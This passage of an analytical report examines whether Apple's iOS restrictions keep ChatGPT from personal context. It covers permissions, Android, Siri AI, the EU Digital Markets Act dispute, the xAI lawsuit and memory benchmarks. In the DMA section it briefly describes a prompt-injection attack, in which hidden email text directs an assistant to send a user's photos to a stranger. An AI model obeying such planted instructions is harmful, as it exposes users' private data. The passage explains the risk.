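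They do make the data slower and more awkward to collect. Several conditions matter for an assistant:

- The app should request only data that is relevant to its core functionality.
- It may not require users to turn on location or notifications in order to use it.
- The developer may not reuse data for a new purpose without further consent, unless the law explicitly permits it.
- The app must get explicit consent for any recording and show or sound a clear indication while it records.

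The condition about core functionality is hard to apply to ChatGPT, because almost anything about a person could be relevant to an assistant that answers any question. OpenAI can't be sure in advance what Apple's reviewers will accept. The condition on reuse could also matter, because if someone shares their location to get restaurant tips, OpenAI can't use the record of their movements for something unrelated without asking again.

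These conditions fit Fadell's complaint at MIT about the number of requests better than what he told Fortune. To let ChatGPT use everything the table marks as readable, a user would have to approve about nine kinds of access: location, microphone, camera, motion, health, home accessories, contacts, calendar and screen. Some of these involve further choices, such as exact or approximate location. Approving them all is tedious, but Apple allows an app to request them all.

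### What ChatGPT already takes in on the iPhone

OpenAI already uses many of the kinds of access that Apple allows:

- **Location:** Sharing the device's location is optional and off by default, according to OpenAI's help page for the iPhone app. Without it, OpenAI still collects the IP address, from which it can estimate the user's country, state and city. Users who turn sharing on may be able to give only an approximate position, as OpenAI explains on its page about search.
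- **Voice:** Users can talk to ChatGPT. With a setting called Background Conversations, they can continue after switching to another app or locking the phone.
- **Camera and screen:** In December 2024 OpenAI added live video to voice conversations, so that users can point the camera at an object and ask about it. They can also share the phone's screen.
- **Health:** In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, to which iPhone users can connect records from Apple's Health app.
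- **Mail and calendars:** Since August 2025 paying users have been able to connect accounts such as Gmail and Google Calendar.

OpenAI announced location sharing as a new ChatGPT feature in late March 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Enables Location Sharing For More Localized Near Me Results* (2026). That was almost three years after the iPhone app came out and ten months after OpenAI said it was buying the hardware company io. Apple had let apps request location the whole time. GPS is the first sensor on Fadell's list. If OpenAI had bought io because it badly needed GPS data, it would probably have asked iPhone users for it sooner.

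ChatGPT's connection to Gmail or Google Calendar does not depend on iOS. The user signs in once, and OpenAI's servers then fetch the emails or appointments from Google's servers. ChatGPT can get data from any online account that offers a similar connection. It mostly can't get text messages this way, because Apple's iMessage offers no such connection.

An app that combined the calendar, GPS and motion data could answer "Should I leave now?" on an ordinary iPhone. It could also alert the user without being asked, since OpenAI's servers can do the calculation and send a notification. OpenAI has tried a limited form of this with Pulse, a feature launched in September 2025 that prepares a daily set of updates without a new request and can draw on connected mail and calendars.

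### What the plumber said

Questions about the past are harder to answer. Suppose a plumber looks at a leaking boiler at 8:40 a.m. and says that a valve has cracked, the hot water should stay off, and he will come back on Thursday with a new part. At 7 p.m. his customer asks ChatGPT, "What did the plumber say this morning?"

If a plumber rings the doorbell while ChatGPT is closed or suspended, iOS prevents the app from switching on the microphone to hear the conversation. Microphone permission doesn't change this, because it only lets an app start recording while it is open.

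The customer could have started a recording at breakfast. The app would have needed microphone permission and a background audio mode, and iOS would have shown the orange dot all morning. Apple's rule requires the user's consent but does not settle whether the plumber should have agreed too. A call from the customer's mother at 8:50 would have taken over the microphone, and the app might not have been able to resume recording until the customer reopened it. A phone left in the kitchen would also have missed a conversation beside a boiler upstairs, because of its position rather than any limit in iOS.

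If a plumber pointed at a cracked valve and said, "It's that one," ChatGPT couldn't tell from the audio alone which valve he meant. The customer would have to open the app and point her phone's camera at the valve. iOS allows the app to use the camera while it is on the screen, but would cut off the video as soon as she switched to another app to answer a message.

iOS gives ChatGPT no access to text messages. If a plumber texts a customer his price, she has to copy the message into the app or give it a screenshot. If he emails the price instead, ChatGPT can find it through her connected Gmail account. It can also read about his Thursday visit if she has put it in her calendar.

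ChatGPT may be able to work out from a user's calendar and an email that a plumber came and what the repair will cost, but it can't repeat what the plumber said about the hot water, because nothing recorded the conversation.

A companion device that listened all day would have that part of the answer, but not the price, which the plumber sent by text. The customer could have recorded the same part by dictating a twenty-second note to ChatGPT after the plumber left, which Apple's rules allow, but she would have had to know at 9 a.m. what she would want to ask at 7 p.m. This is the best case for Fadell's theory, since the value of continuous sensing lies in capturing moments that nobody thought to record.

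### The same assistant on Android

Google's Android, which runs on most of the world's smartphones, lets an assistant read more than iOS allows. In Android's settings, a user can give an app access to every notification, including the text of incoming messages, although recent versions hide one-time passcodes from most apps. An assistant with this access could have read the plumber's price when it arrived.

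Android also lets people choose another company's app as their default assistant. When the user calls up that assistant, Android can give it the text on the screen and a screenshot, with the user's permission. Google's store policy also lets a default assistant request access to stored text messages, which most apps may not do. Apps can also read the screen continuously and press buttons through the accessibility service, which Google designed for people with disabilities, but Google restricts what apps may use it for.

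Android and iOS differ less on continuous sensing. Android also prevents most apps from turning on the microphone or camera in the background. An app usually has to start recording while it is open and display a notification for as long as it records. But Android lets the default assistant start the microphone without being open, and an app that follows the rules can keep the camera running after the user leaves it. In July 2026, Google also added an obligation matching Apple's rule on sharing data with third-party AI, according to *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, a guide by the software-testing company QAwerk.

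Android users have been able to make ChatGPT their default assistant since 2025, but OpenAI has made little visible use of the extra freedom Android allows. ChatGPT is not known to read Android users' notifications, and screen sharing works much the same as on the iPhone, with the user starting each session. PPC Land reported that OpenAI launched location sharing on the iPhone and the web first and listed Android as "coming soon". If Apple's rules were the main obstacle, we would expect OpenAI to collect much more data about its Android users than about its iPhone users, and there is little sign that it does.

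OpenAI may have other reasons for holding back on Android. It probably wants ChatGPT to work the same way on every phone, in which case Apple's stricter rules also limit the Android version. iPhone owners are also especially valuable customers, above all in the United States, where they are the majority. And many people would be alarmed if an AI company asked to read all their notifications. The first two reasons are compatible with Fadell's theory, since they explain why Apple's rules could matter so much to a company that also has Android users. But people would be at least as alarmed by a new device with a microphone.

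Most smartphones already allow an assistant to read notifications and the screen, yet OpenAI still wants its own hardware, so Apple's rules can't be the whole reason. OpenAI's wish for control, which appears in its strategy paper, more easily explains why Android isn't enough, because Google sets Android's rules and makes a rival assistant, Gemini.

### Which parts of the claim hold

Fadell's claim is literally true of text messages, other apps' notifications and most of the data stored in other apps, because no iPhone permission lets ChatGPT read them. But these are all digital context, which the sensors he expects OpenAI to rebuild would not collect.

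Fadell's claim is true of the camera and microphone only if OpenAI needs to collect data continuously. An iPhone app can't film in the background, and it can record audio there only if the user has started the recording, and only until something interrupts it. Location is less restricted, and an app with permission can track its user in the background for hours. If Fadell meant that OpenAI can't use an iPhone app to build an assistant that notices everything by itself, he was right.

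Fadell's claim to Fortune was broader, and it is wrong as a general statement about GPS, microphones and cameras, because ChatGPT uses all three on the iPhone today. His remark to Edwards about the home was also too strong. An app with permission can read whether a connected door is locked or how warm a room is, though generally only while the app is open. It can't listen through the microphones in Apple's HomePod speaker, and a speaker made by OpenAI would fill that gap.

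## What Apple reserves for Siri, and what European law makes it share

If a plumber texts his price to a customer with an iPhone, Siri can find the message later but ChatGPT can't. Fadell attributes differences like this to Apple's concern for privacy. Apple could also have a competitive reason, because Siri and ChatGPT are rivals and personal data makes an assistant more useful. The access Apple gives Siri and the way it has reacted when regulators told it to share make the two reasons easier to tell apart.

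### What Siri can read and do

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant for iOS 27. According to Apple (2026), Siri AI can search a user's messages, emails and photos, for instance to find a restaurant a friend recommended in a text. It can answer questions about what is on the screen and carry out actions in apps, such as drafting an email or adding a recipe to Notes. It can also use content from other companies' apps if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, the iPhone's search system.

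According to MacRumors, Spotlight indexes content from apps such as Mail, Calendar and Messages, and a separate "app toolbox" picks out the app functions that might help with a request. If the customer asked Siri what the plumber charges, Siri could find his text in the index and pass the relevant lines to a model, which would write the answer.

According to Apple, the index and toolbox work entirely on the phone. The model can run there too, or on servers in a system Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple promises that this system does not store personal data and that nobody, including Apple, can access it. Outside experts can check whether Apple keeps this promise.

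Apple presents the models as its own, but MacRumors reported in *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) that the chatbot version of Siri would be based on Google's Gemini models. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, says the Gemini models in Private Cloud Compute run in Google's cloud on Nvidia hardware. If so, Apple is willing to send personal data to a competitor's data center as long as the competitor can't read or keep it.

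Siri also has an advantage in physical context, because it responds to "Hey Siri" at any time, while the user has to open ChatGPT first. But Siri AI, as Apple describes it, does not record a room all day, so it couldn't have reported what the plumber said aloud about the hot water either. Nearly everything that Apple reserves for Siri is digital context.

### When Siri passes a request to ChatGPT

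Since December 2024, Siri has been able to pass requests to ChatGPT under an agreement between Apple and OpenAI. Suppose a user photographs a boiler's display and asks what the error code means. Siri suggests using ChatGPT and, by default, asks before sending anything. If the user agrees, iOS sends the question and photo to OpenAI, and Siri shows the answer OpenAI returns.

Under the terms Apple announced with the feature, Apple hides the user's IP address, and OpenAI does not store requests from people who have not connected a ChatGPT account. If a user has connected one, OpenAI's own data policies apply, so the company can save the exchange in the user's history.

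ChatGPT receives the request but not the index that Siri can search. If Siri passes on the question "Should I leave now?", ChatGPT cannot take into account the user's 3 p.m. dentist's appointment unless the user mentions it or has separately connected a calendar to ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore gains users and questions from the agreement, but little of the context Fadell thinks it needs.

According to MacRumors, Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that iOS 27 would extend the arrangement to other chatbots through a feature called Extensions. A user with Claude or Gemini installed could send a request to that app instead of Siri. Gadget Hacks, a phone tips site, quotes wording from test versions of iOS that describes agents from installed apps working with Siri. It adds that the user has to confirm before any data leaves Apple's systems. Apple's June announcement of Siri AI does not mention Extensions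 or ChatGPT, so the evidence for the feature comes from these reports.

In the reports, Extensions works like the existing ChatGPT handover, where the other assistant receives a request and sends back an answer. Nothing in the reports suggests the other assistant could search the user's messages or operate other apps. Bloomberg suggested that Apple would earn more from AI subscriptions sold through the App Store. Apple can therefore profit from rival assistants while keeping the most useful data for Siri.

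### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a European Union law that imposes extra duties on the owners of the largest technology platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Apple is a gatekeeper for iOS, iPadOS, the App Store and the Safari browser. Article 6(7) requires Apple to give other companies free access to the hardware and software features of iOS that its own products and services use. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* explains that Apple may take measures to protect the integrity of the system, but only if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and Apple can justify them. A gatekeeper that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements.

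The Commission, which enforces the DMA, spelled out part of this duty in two decisions on 19 March 2025. They tell Apple how to comply but do not find that it broke the law, so they carry no fines. The first covers nine features that connected devices use, such as watches and headphones. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* gives the deadlines:

| Feature | What another company's device or app could do | Deadline for the full feature |
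|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Show iPhone notifications and react to them | 1 June 2026 |
| Pairing by proximity | Connect when the user brings it near the phone | 1 June 2026 |
| Background execution | Exchange data with the phone while its app is off the screen | End of 2026 |
| Automatic Wi-Fi connection | Join networks the iPhone has saved | End of 2025, with further network data by 1 June 2026 |
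| Direct Wi-Fi link | Send large amounts of data to the phone quickly | iOS 26, with a later upgrade to a newer standard |
| Close-range file transfer | Offer an alternative to Apple's AirDrop | End of 2026 |
| Media casting | Offer an alternative to Apple's AirPlay | End of 2026 |
| Automatic audio switching | Move headphones between a phone and a computer | 1 June 2026, with one function due a year later |
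| NFC (short-range radio) | Receive payment card details for use in shops | End of 2025 |

Apple must not make these features less effective for other companies or add steps for their users. When it improves a feature for its own devices, it must offer the improvement to other companies too.

Several of the features would help the companion device Fadell describes, which would send its data through the user's phone. Background execution would let the device's iPhone app keep exchanging data with it after the user switched to another app. A direct Wi-Fi link could carry video. Neither feature would let the device search old messages or use other apps, because the nine features connect devices to the phone and do not open the index that Siri searches.

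The Commission's timetable shows what Apple had to deliver by each date, not what it has delivered. Apple has delivered notification forwarding in the EU and attached its own privacy rules. iOS 26 added Wi-Fi Aware, an industry standard for direct links between devices, in all countries. In early December 2026, the deadlines for background execution, file transfer and casting were a few weeks away.

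Press reports in November 2025 said Apple planned to stop iPhones in the EU from automatically passing saved Wi-Fi networks to the Apple Watch, so that it would not have to share them with competing devices. Apple appears to have created equality by removing the feature from its own watch, which meant that rival watches gained nothing. It had a plausible privacy reason, since a list of networks can reveal where someone has been.

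The second decision sets out how Apple must handle requests for other features. Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible, and development may take 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on difficulty. The whole process can take up to 24 months. If OpenAI asked for something in January 2027, it might have to wait until January 2029, long after it hopes to have sold its first device.

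### The Siri AI dispute

The Commission has done more to open Android to AI assistants than the iPhone. In April 2026 it proposed measures that would let competing assistants carry out tasks in Android apps, such as sending an email or ordering food. A final decision, which would make the measures binding on Google, was due by 27 July, according to Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank. Both AI proceedings described in the Commission's Q&A concern Google. The Commission relies on the general wording of Article 6(7) for assistants on the iPhone.

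The DMA can also regulate virtual assistants in their own right, but Constantin (2026) reported in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* that the Commission had not designated any by mid-September 2026. Siri still comes under the law indirectly because it uses iOS features.

Apple responded by leaving Siri AI out of iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says that regulators would force the company to give any assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. A rival assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases and open files without ongoing supervision by the user. Apple points out that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

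An attacker could do this by hiding text in an ordinary email that tells the assistant to find the user's photos and send them to a stranger. An assistant with access to both mail and photos might obey. The danger grows with the number of things the assistant can read and do, and it also applies to Siri. Private Cloud Compute is meant to stop anyone from reading data on a server, but it does not by itself stop an assistant from following a malicious instruction. Apple may have better defenses than its rivals, but it would have to show this to justify different treatment.

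Apple has a stronger argument about what happens to data after an assistant reads it. A message that Siri reads stays on the phone or goes to a system designed not to keep it. If an outside assistant reads the same message, its maker may store the message for years, and a thief or a court could later obtain it. Even if the user consents to this risk, the person who wrote the message has not.

Apple says it proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could use the same features as Siri AI. Apple would have launched Siri AI in the EU and introduced the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused the proposal.

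The Commission describes the same talks differently. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, according to Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*. He argued that no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during that time. He also noted that Siri AI is "powered by Google". In its Q&A, the Commission says access for other companies would depend on the user's consent and that Apple should not choose which AI tools Europeans may use.

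The two accounts can be reconciled. If Siri AI launched at once and the intermediary arrived in stages, rivals would have had to wait for some features while iPhone owners got used to Siri. Apple could describe this as a careful rollout and the Commission as an exemption. Apple's announcement gives no technical details of the intermediary, so outsiders can't judge whether it would have given rivals everything Siri has. But Apple's offer suggests that the company thinks safe access for rivals is possible, and that the disagreement was partly about when rivals would get it.

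Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on the Mac in the EU. Apple is not a gatekeeper for macOS, so releasing Siri AI there does not oblige it to give rivals the same access. This shows that Apple objects to the duty to share rather than to Siri AI's own use of personal data. The privacy concern could still be valid, although Apple already lets Mac users grant other companies' apps Full Disk Access.

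Apple chief executive Tim Cook and EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen discussed the dispute in a video call on 30 June 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that Siri AI remained blocked on iPhones in the EU after the call.

### Apple's challenge in court

Apple had already challenged the March 2025 rules for connected devices at the EU's General Court on 30 May 2025, calling them "deeply flawed", according to *Apple Appeals EU Digital Markets Act Interoperability Rules* (2025). The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that campaigns for users' control over technology, received permission to support the Commission in the case, according to its announcement, *Apple vs. EU Commission* (2026).

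In a separate case about its status as a gatekeeper, Apple argued that the DMA conflicts with EU protections for security, privacy and property, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court* (2025). The General Court dismissed that case in July 2026 without deciding whether the interoperability duty, which requires Apple to share iPhone features, is lawful. It held that Apple could not challenge the duty in that case because the Commission had not used it as the legal basis for making Apple a gatekeeper, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) noted that the challenge to the March 2025 decision was still open later that month.

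### What a watch maker wants

Eric Migicovsky, who founded the smartwatch maker Pebble, complained in a March 2025 blog post that other companies' watches can't send text messages from an iPhone or reply to notifications, while the Apple Watch can. He sells watches that compete with Apple's and co-founded Beeper, whose app for using iMessage on Android phones Apple blocked in 2023, but anyone who owns both watches can check his complaint.

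A Pebble can already display iPhone notifications in any country, because iOS has a Bluetooth service that passes them to an accessory if the user allows it. Blocking replies from the watch does little to keep messages private, since the watch has already received them. A faulty or malicious watch might send messages in its owner's name, as Apple could point out, but that risk is a better reason to require safeguards, such as a confirmation on the phone, than to reserve replies for the Apple Watch.

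The Bluetooth service also gives Fadell's theory some support, because a companion device could use it to get digital context that an ordinary iPhone app such as ChatGPT can't. A gadget from OpenAI could receive the plumber's text when it arrived, though it would miss older messages and any that came while it was disconnected. Apple's terms might also limit what OpenAI could do with the text.

### The lawsuit that calls OpenAI Apple's favorite

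In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, accusing them of conspiring to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. According to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025), xAI said Apple had refused its request to integrate its chatbot, Grok. It also said Apple's arrangement with ChatGPT deprived Grok of data from billions of iPhone users. Apple and OpenAI replied that no exclusive deal prevented Apple from adding other chatbots to Siri.

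The suit also accused Apple of pushing Grok down the App Store rankings and delaying its updates, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. Neither practice has an obvious privacy benefit, so if Apple did these things, it would suggest that the company favors some AI companies over others for business reasons. These remain allegations by a competitor that was seeking damages.

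The claim about data is probably exaggerated. OpenAI does not store what Siri sends it from people without a connected account, so it benefits mostly by gaining new users. However, the suit weakens the idea that Apple's rules treat OpenAI especially harshly. When OpenAI bought io in 2025, it already had a place inside Siri that other chatbot makers wanted.

Judge Mark Pittman let the case continue in November 2025 but stressed that he was not ruling on the merits, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. On 14 September 2026, Musk's companies said they had resolved their claims against Apple, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). They did not disclose the terms and kept their claims against OpenAI.

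OpenAI asked to see the settlement because it thought the terms might undermine the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. The court refused, finding the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reported. By then, Apple was suing OpenAI, its former co-defendant, over trade secrets.

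### Telling privacy from competition

Access should depend on what a company does with the data if Apple's reason is privacy, and on whether the company competes with Apple if the reason is competition. Apple's arrangement with Google fits the privacy explanation, because Apple accepts an outside model when the data stays protected, but it also fits the competitive one, because Google's model makes Siri better.

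Apple's argument about data leaving its protection would not apply to a rival assistant that ran entirely on the iPhone with no internet connection, because it could search the user's messages without sending them to anyone. iOS already enforces a similar limit on keyboards from other companies, which have no network access unless the user grants it. Yet Apple's rule that an app can search only its own content in the index also covers apps that work offline, and privacy alone does not explain why.

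Apple might reply that even an offline assistant could delete files or send a message by mistake. That risk could justify stopping the assistant from acting in other apps, but it is a poor reason to stop the assistant from reading.

Apple could also have held Siri AI back until rivals could use the intermediary, and launched both together. This would have protected users just as well, and Apple would have lost only its head start. Apple says the Commission rejected all of its proposals, but in the only timetable Apple has described publicly, Siri AI launches first.

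The evidence therefore suggests that Apple restricts access both to protect personal data and to favor Siri. Apple has built real privacy protections that a company such as OpenAI, which stores conversations on its own servers, does not currently match. But some of Apple's restrictions are broader than those protections require, and the broadest are the ones that benefit Siri.

OpenAI's options depend on which reason is stronger. If Apple mainly wants to protect data, OpenAI could ask it to give a small model running on the phone access to the index, and would have less need for its own hardware. If Apple mainly wants to protect Siri, no safeguard from OpenAI would be enough. OpenAI would have to rely on regulators, whose power over Apple under the DMA applies only in the EU, or persuade people to use a device that Apple does not control.

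## Experiments on whether more context gives better answers

Context greatly improves an assistant's answers to questions that depend on the user's own life, but hardly improves its answers to other questions. Fadell did not make this distinction in his claim to Edwards. In recent experiments, assistants often did best with a small selection of relevant context. Giving them all the available context sometimes made them less accurate or led them to reveal private facts.

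Most of these experiments used weaker models than the best available in December 2026, so their scores probably understate what an assistant can do now. The differences between a model's scores with and without context are still informative.

### Answering a user and training a model

Fadell was talking about using a person's data to help an assistant answer that person. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, OpenAI's software can add their location or calendar to the text that the model processes. This doesn't change the model or improve its answers for other users. In training, by contrast, a company collects examples, often from many people, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model handles those examples better.

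In the quoted remarks, Fadell speaks only of better and quicker answers, not of training, although a reader could take "the real-world data ChatGPT needs" in the headline of Edwards's article to mean training data. OpenAI might also want a device's recordings for training, but that would be a separate reason to build hardware.

*EgoLife* (2025) recorded six people's daily lives for a week with wearable cameras. The researchers let a model search a participant's recordings for answers, and also trained it further on the first day's video so that it would recognize the people in it. The extra training raised its average score on questions about the week from 33.1% to 36.0%. However, the model relied too much on what it had seen on the first day. If someone wore a blue shirt that day, it might later mistake another person in blue for them.

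### One question at three levels of context

Suppose a man at home asks, "Should I leave now?" It is 2:10 p.m., and he has a dentist appointment at 3. The trip takes 25 minutes by car or 45 minutes by bus. At breakfast he told his wife she could take the car.

| Context | What the assistant knows | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about the trip | "Where are you going, and when do you need to be there?" |
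| Location and time | He is at home and it is 2:10 p.m. | "Where are you going?" |
| Full audio and video of the day | He has no car, and he has an appointment at 3 if he mentioned it or looked at a reminder | "Leave in five minutes and take the bus." |

If the assistant knows the time and the man's location, he only has to name the dentist for it to look up travel times. With access to his calendar, it would also know where he is going, but it would probably assume that he was driving and tell him to leave by 2:35. If he then had to take the bus, he would arrive 20 minutes late.

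A single remark in the recording prevents this mistake. If the device had been on since 7 a.m., it would have recorded for just over seven hours, and a ten-second remark would be about 0.04% of that. The assistant would have to find the remark, realize that it affected the trip, and check that nothing had changed since then. His wife might have come home at noon, for example. Each step can go wrong, and researchers have tested all three.

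### Remembering past conversations

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It tested one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with different kinds of memory. In one condition, the model had no memory. In another, the software filled the prompt (the text the model reads before answering) with as much of the recent history as would fit. In the others, a memory system stored the history and retrieved only the parts that seemed relevant to the question.

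Four of the tests use questions about earlier conversations. LoCoMo and LongMemEval mainly test recall, BEAM uses very long conversations, and STALE tests whether the model detects that a fact has changed. Evo-Memory instead gives the model a series of problems in mathematics, science and the use of software functions, and tests whether experience with earlier problems helps with later ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

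| Test | No memory | Recent history in the prompt | Best system that selects memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 0.7 | 93.8 | 89.4 |
| LongMemEval | 6.8 | 51.0 | 73.2 |
| BEAM, longest conversations tested | 15.6 | 29.9 | 59.7 |
| STALE | 10.6 | 69.8 | 56.5 |
| Evo-Memory | 80.4 | 81.8 | 81.4 |

Fadell's claim holds for the four tests about earlier conversations. A model without access to a conversation can't answer questions about it, so almost any memory produces a large gain. On Evo-Memory, however, no memory system added more than 1.4 percentage points. ChatGPT will probably give much the same solution to an equation whether or not it has data on where the user had lunch.

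The results are less clear about whether too much context distracts a model. On LongMemEval, selecting memories beat supplying the recent history by 22 points. The average history in the usual version of this test is about 115,000 tokens (word fragments), according to *RecMem* (2026). Goel and colleagues' prompts averaged about 127,000 tokens, so most of each history probably fit, and the model still missed many answers in it. The longest BEAM conversations run to about a million tokens, so most of the history did not fit, and the low score there mainly reflects missing context.

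Other models handle long prompts better. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66.6% on LongMemEval with the full history and 65.6% with the best memory system. Goel and colleagues had switched off their model's step-by-step reasoning, which may have made long histories harder for it. They also ran each configuration only once and warn that other settings could change the rankings. A long history does not always lower accuracy, but a good selection from it can give about the same accuracy with far less text.

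Specialized systems have scored higher on LongMemEval. *Beyond Recall* (2026) puts published results at 68% to 85%, and *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) cites a February 2026 result of 95% from the software company Mastra. A widely cited 96.6% score for a system called MemPalace comes from an easier test. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) explains that MemPalace succeeds if one of the five conversations it retrieves contains the answer, and no model has to answer the question.

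Recalling a stated fact is also easier than using it well. According to *Beyond Recall*, all the answers in LongMemEval are facts stated in the conversation. *UTILMEM* (2026) tests whether assistants can combine scattered hints from a long history into useful advice, and finds that they often have access to the right memories but don't use them properly.

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, which tests whether a model can follow changes in a person's tastes and circumstances. The test has 20 invented people, more than 180 conversation histories and about 6,000 questions. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reports that even leading models struggled with the original test, and describes a successor that relies more on preferences people reveal without stating them. In the dentist example, the assistant would have to connect "you can take the car" with a question that doesn't mention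 a car.

Stored facts also go out of date. The best model scored about 70% on STALE, so even it often failed to recognize or act on a change. When users asked an assistant to forget a fact, the best system in Goel and colleagues' tests did so 47% of the time, and three of the five systems never did. No system carried out more than 4% of requests to change a fact. The researchers connected the systems through their own software, which left out some of the original features, so the commercial versions may do better.

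These large gains come from typed conversations, which OpenAI can store without any new sensors.

### Searching a week of video and sound

Recordings from wearable cameras are closer to what Fadell's companion device would collect. *EgoLife* tested its models on 500 of its own multiple-choice questions about a week of one participant's recordings. In one condition, the model saw only a half-hour segment of video. In the other, it could search written descriptions of the whole week and then examine the three most relevant 30-second clips.

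Searching the whole week improved the model's score only when the evidence was older. The model scored 35.4% with the search and 25.0% without it when the evidence was more than a day old, compared with 27.2% and 28.2% when it was less than two hours old. These scores are low for a multiple-choice test, where random guesses are sometimes right.

The researchers also compared types of data. Descriptions based on sound alone scored 28.1% on average, those based on video alone 33.6%, and those based on both 36.0%. When the researchers replaced the model's descriptions with ones based on human annotations of the same video and sound, the score rose to 45.5%. Describing the recording accurately therefore helped more than adding sound to video. A better model could provide some of that improvement without any new sensor.

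Models have improved a lot since then. In *Beyond the Timeline* (2026), GPT-5 scored 48.6% on the EgoLife questions by itself and 65.6% with a system that organized the recordings into a searchable memory. In November 2026, Choi, Park and colleagues reached 66.8% in *VMSA*. Their system keeps descriptions of short clips, a record of what each person or object did, and an overview of the whole video. It rechecks the original footage when these are not enough. GPT-5's 17-point gain came from organizing the same recordings better.

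Questions that require several pieces of evidence remain much harder. *EgoMemReason* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 such questions about the EgoLife recordings. Some are about the order of events on different days, and others are about where a person usually does something. On average, a question needs evidence from five separate moments. The best of 17 systems scored 39.6% in May 2026, and Choi and colleagues' system scored 38.6% six months later.

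Wang and colleagues also tried giving the models many more video frames or adding captions and transcripts, but neither consistently improved the answers. This is some of the most direct evidence against Fadell's wording, because the extra material came from the right person and the right week.

*EgoMonth* (2026) covers longer periods, with more than 300 hours of recordings from 20 people over 20 to 120 days. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.8% on its questions, compared with 94.2% for humans. The questions differ from EgoLife's, so the higher score does not mean a month is easier to search than a week. As with EgoMemReason, accuracy depended on finding the right evidence as well as on the number of frames.

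All these researchers chose questions that the recordings could answer, so their scores can't show how often people would ask such questions. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The team connected Meta's camera glasses to an AI agent through an app for iPhone and Android, and four of them used the system in daily life for an average of about 14 days each.

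The four users were testing their own invention, so they were not typical. They made 555 requests. The camera contributed to 39% of them, and 12% asked the agent to recall something from the past. Requests that didn't need the camera often drew on email, calendars or the web. Some requests showed the benefit of constant recording. During a casual conversation, one researcher realized it was worth keeping and told the system to save it, including what people had already said. The customer whose plumber explained the repair at 8:40 a.m. would also have needed a system that could save earlier speech.

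Health questions can depend even more on recorded data. An assistant can't answer "Did I sleep less this week than last week?" without a record of both weeks. Liu and colleagues' system could answer "What have I eaten this week?" only because its users had been photographing their meals. But for "Why am I so tired?", a sleep record helps if the cause is poor sleep and may mislead if the cause is an illness that the sensors don't detect. iPhone users can already share some of this data with ChatGPT.

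### Deciding when to speak

A proactive assistant also has to judge whether the user wants help. *ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 1,000 everyday situations, each describing what a person sees and hears, along with any phone notifications. In one example, someone reaches a bus stop just after the bus has left, and a good assistant would look up the next one. The model rates the need for help from 1 to 5 and acts if the rating is at least 3.

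The researchers tested their system with and without a profile of the user's habits and preferences. A small Llama model made the right decision in 87.4% of cases with the profile and 80.6% without it. The profile mainly helped the model notice when someone needed help, reducing missed cases from 8.1% to 3.0%. Unwanted interruptions fell less, from 11.2% to 9.5%. On a smaller set of 300 cases with actual video and sound, the profile raised accuracy from 72.0% to 83.0%.

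People wrote only 200 of the original examples, and language models generated the rest. Real life also contains many more moments when nobody wants help. An assistant that made 100 such decisions a day and interrupted wrongly in 9.5% of them would send its user nine or ten unwanted messages a day.

In *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the same group then tested a new system outside the laboratory. Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life in five cities. They wore smart glasses or a chest camera and carried an Android phone, which recorded sound, movement and location. Afterwards they watched their own videos and marked when they would have liked help.

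The researchers removed parts of the context and measured the change in F1, a score that falls when the assistant misses a need or interrupts for no reason. Removing the user's profile lowered F1 by 15.1%, and removing the recent history, which helped the assistant avoid repeating itself, lowered it by 21.2%. Physical context mattered too, because the system missed more needs when the camera took pictures less often. This happened mostly when people moved through changing surroundings, such as shops, and the lower rate did little harm while they stayed still.

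An assistant did better with relevant facts from a user's profile than with the whole profile. On the 300 cases from the earlier study, ProAgent picked out the profile facts that fitted the current scene. It was up to 13.9% more accurate than versions that received all the facts or a random selection, and its profile text was 6.5 times shorter. A fact about someone's diet is useful in a restaurant but can prompt the assistant to interrupt when they are only walking past one.

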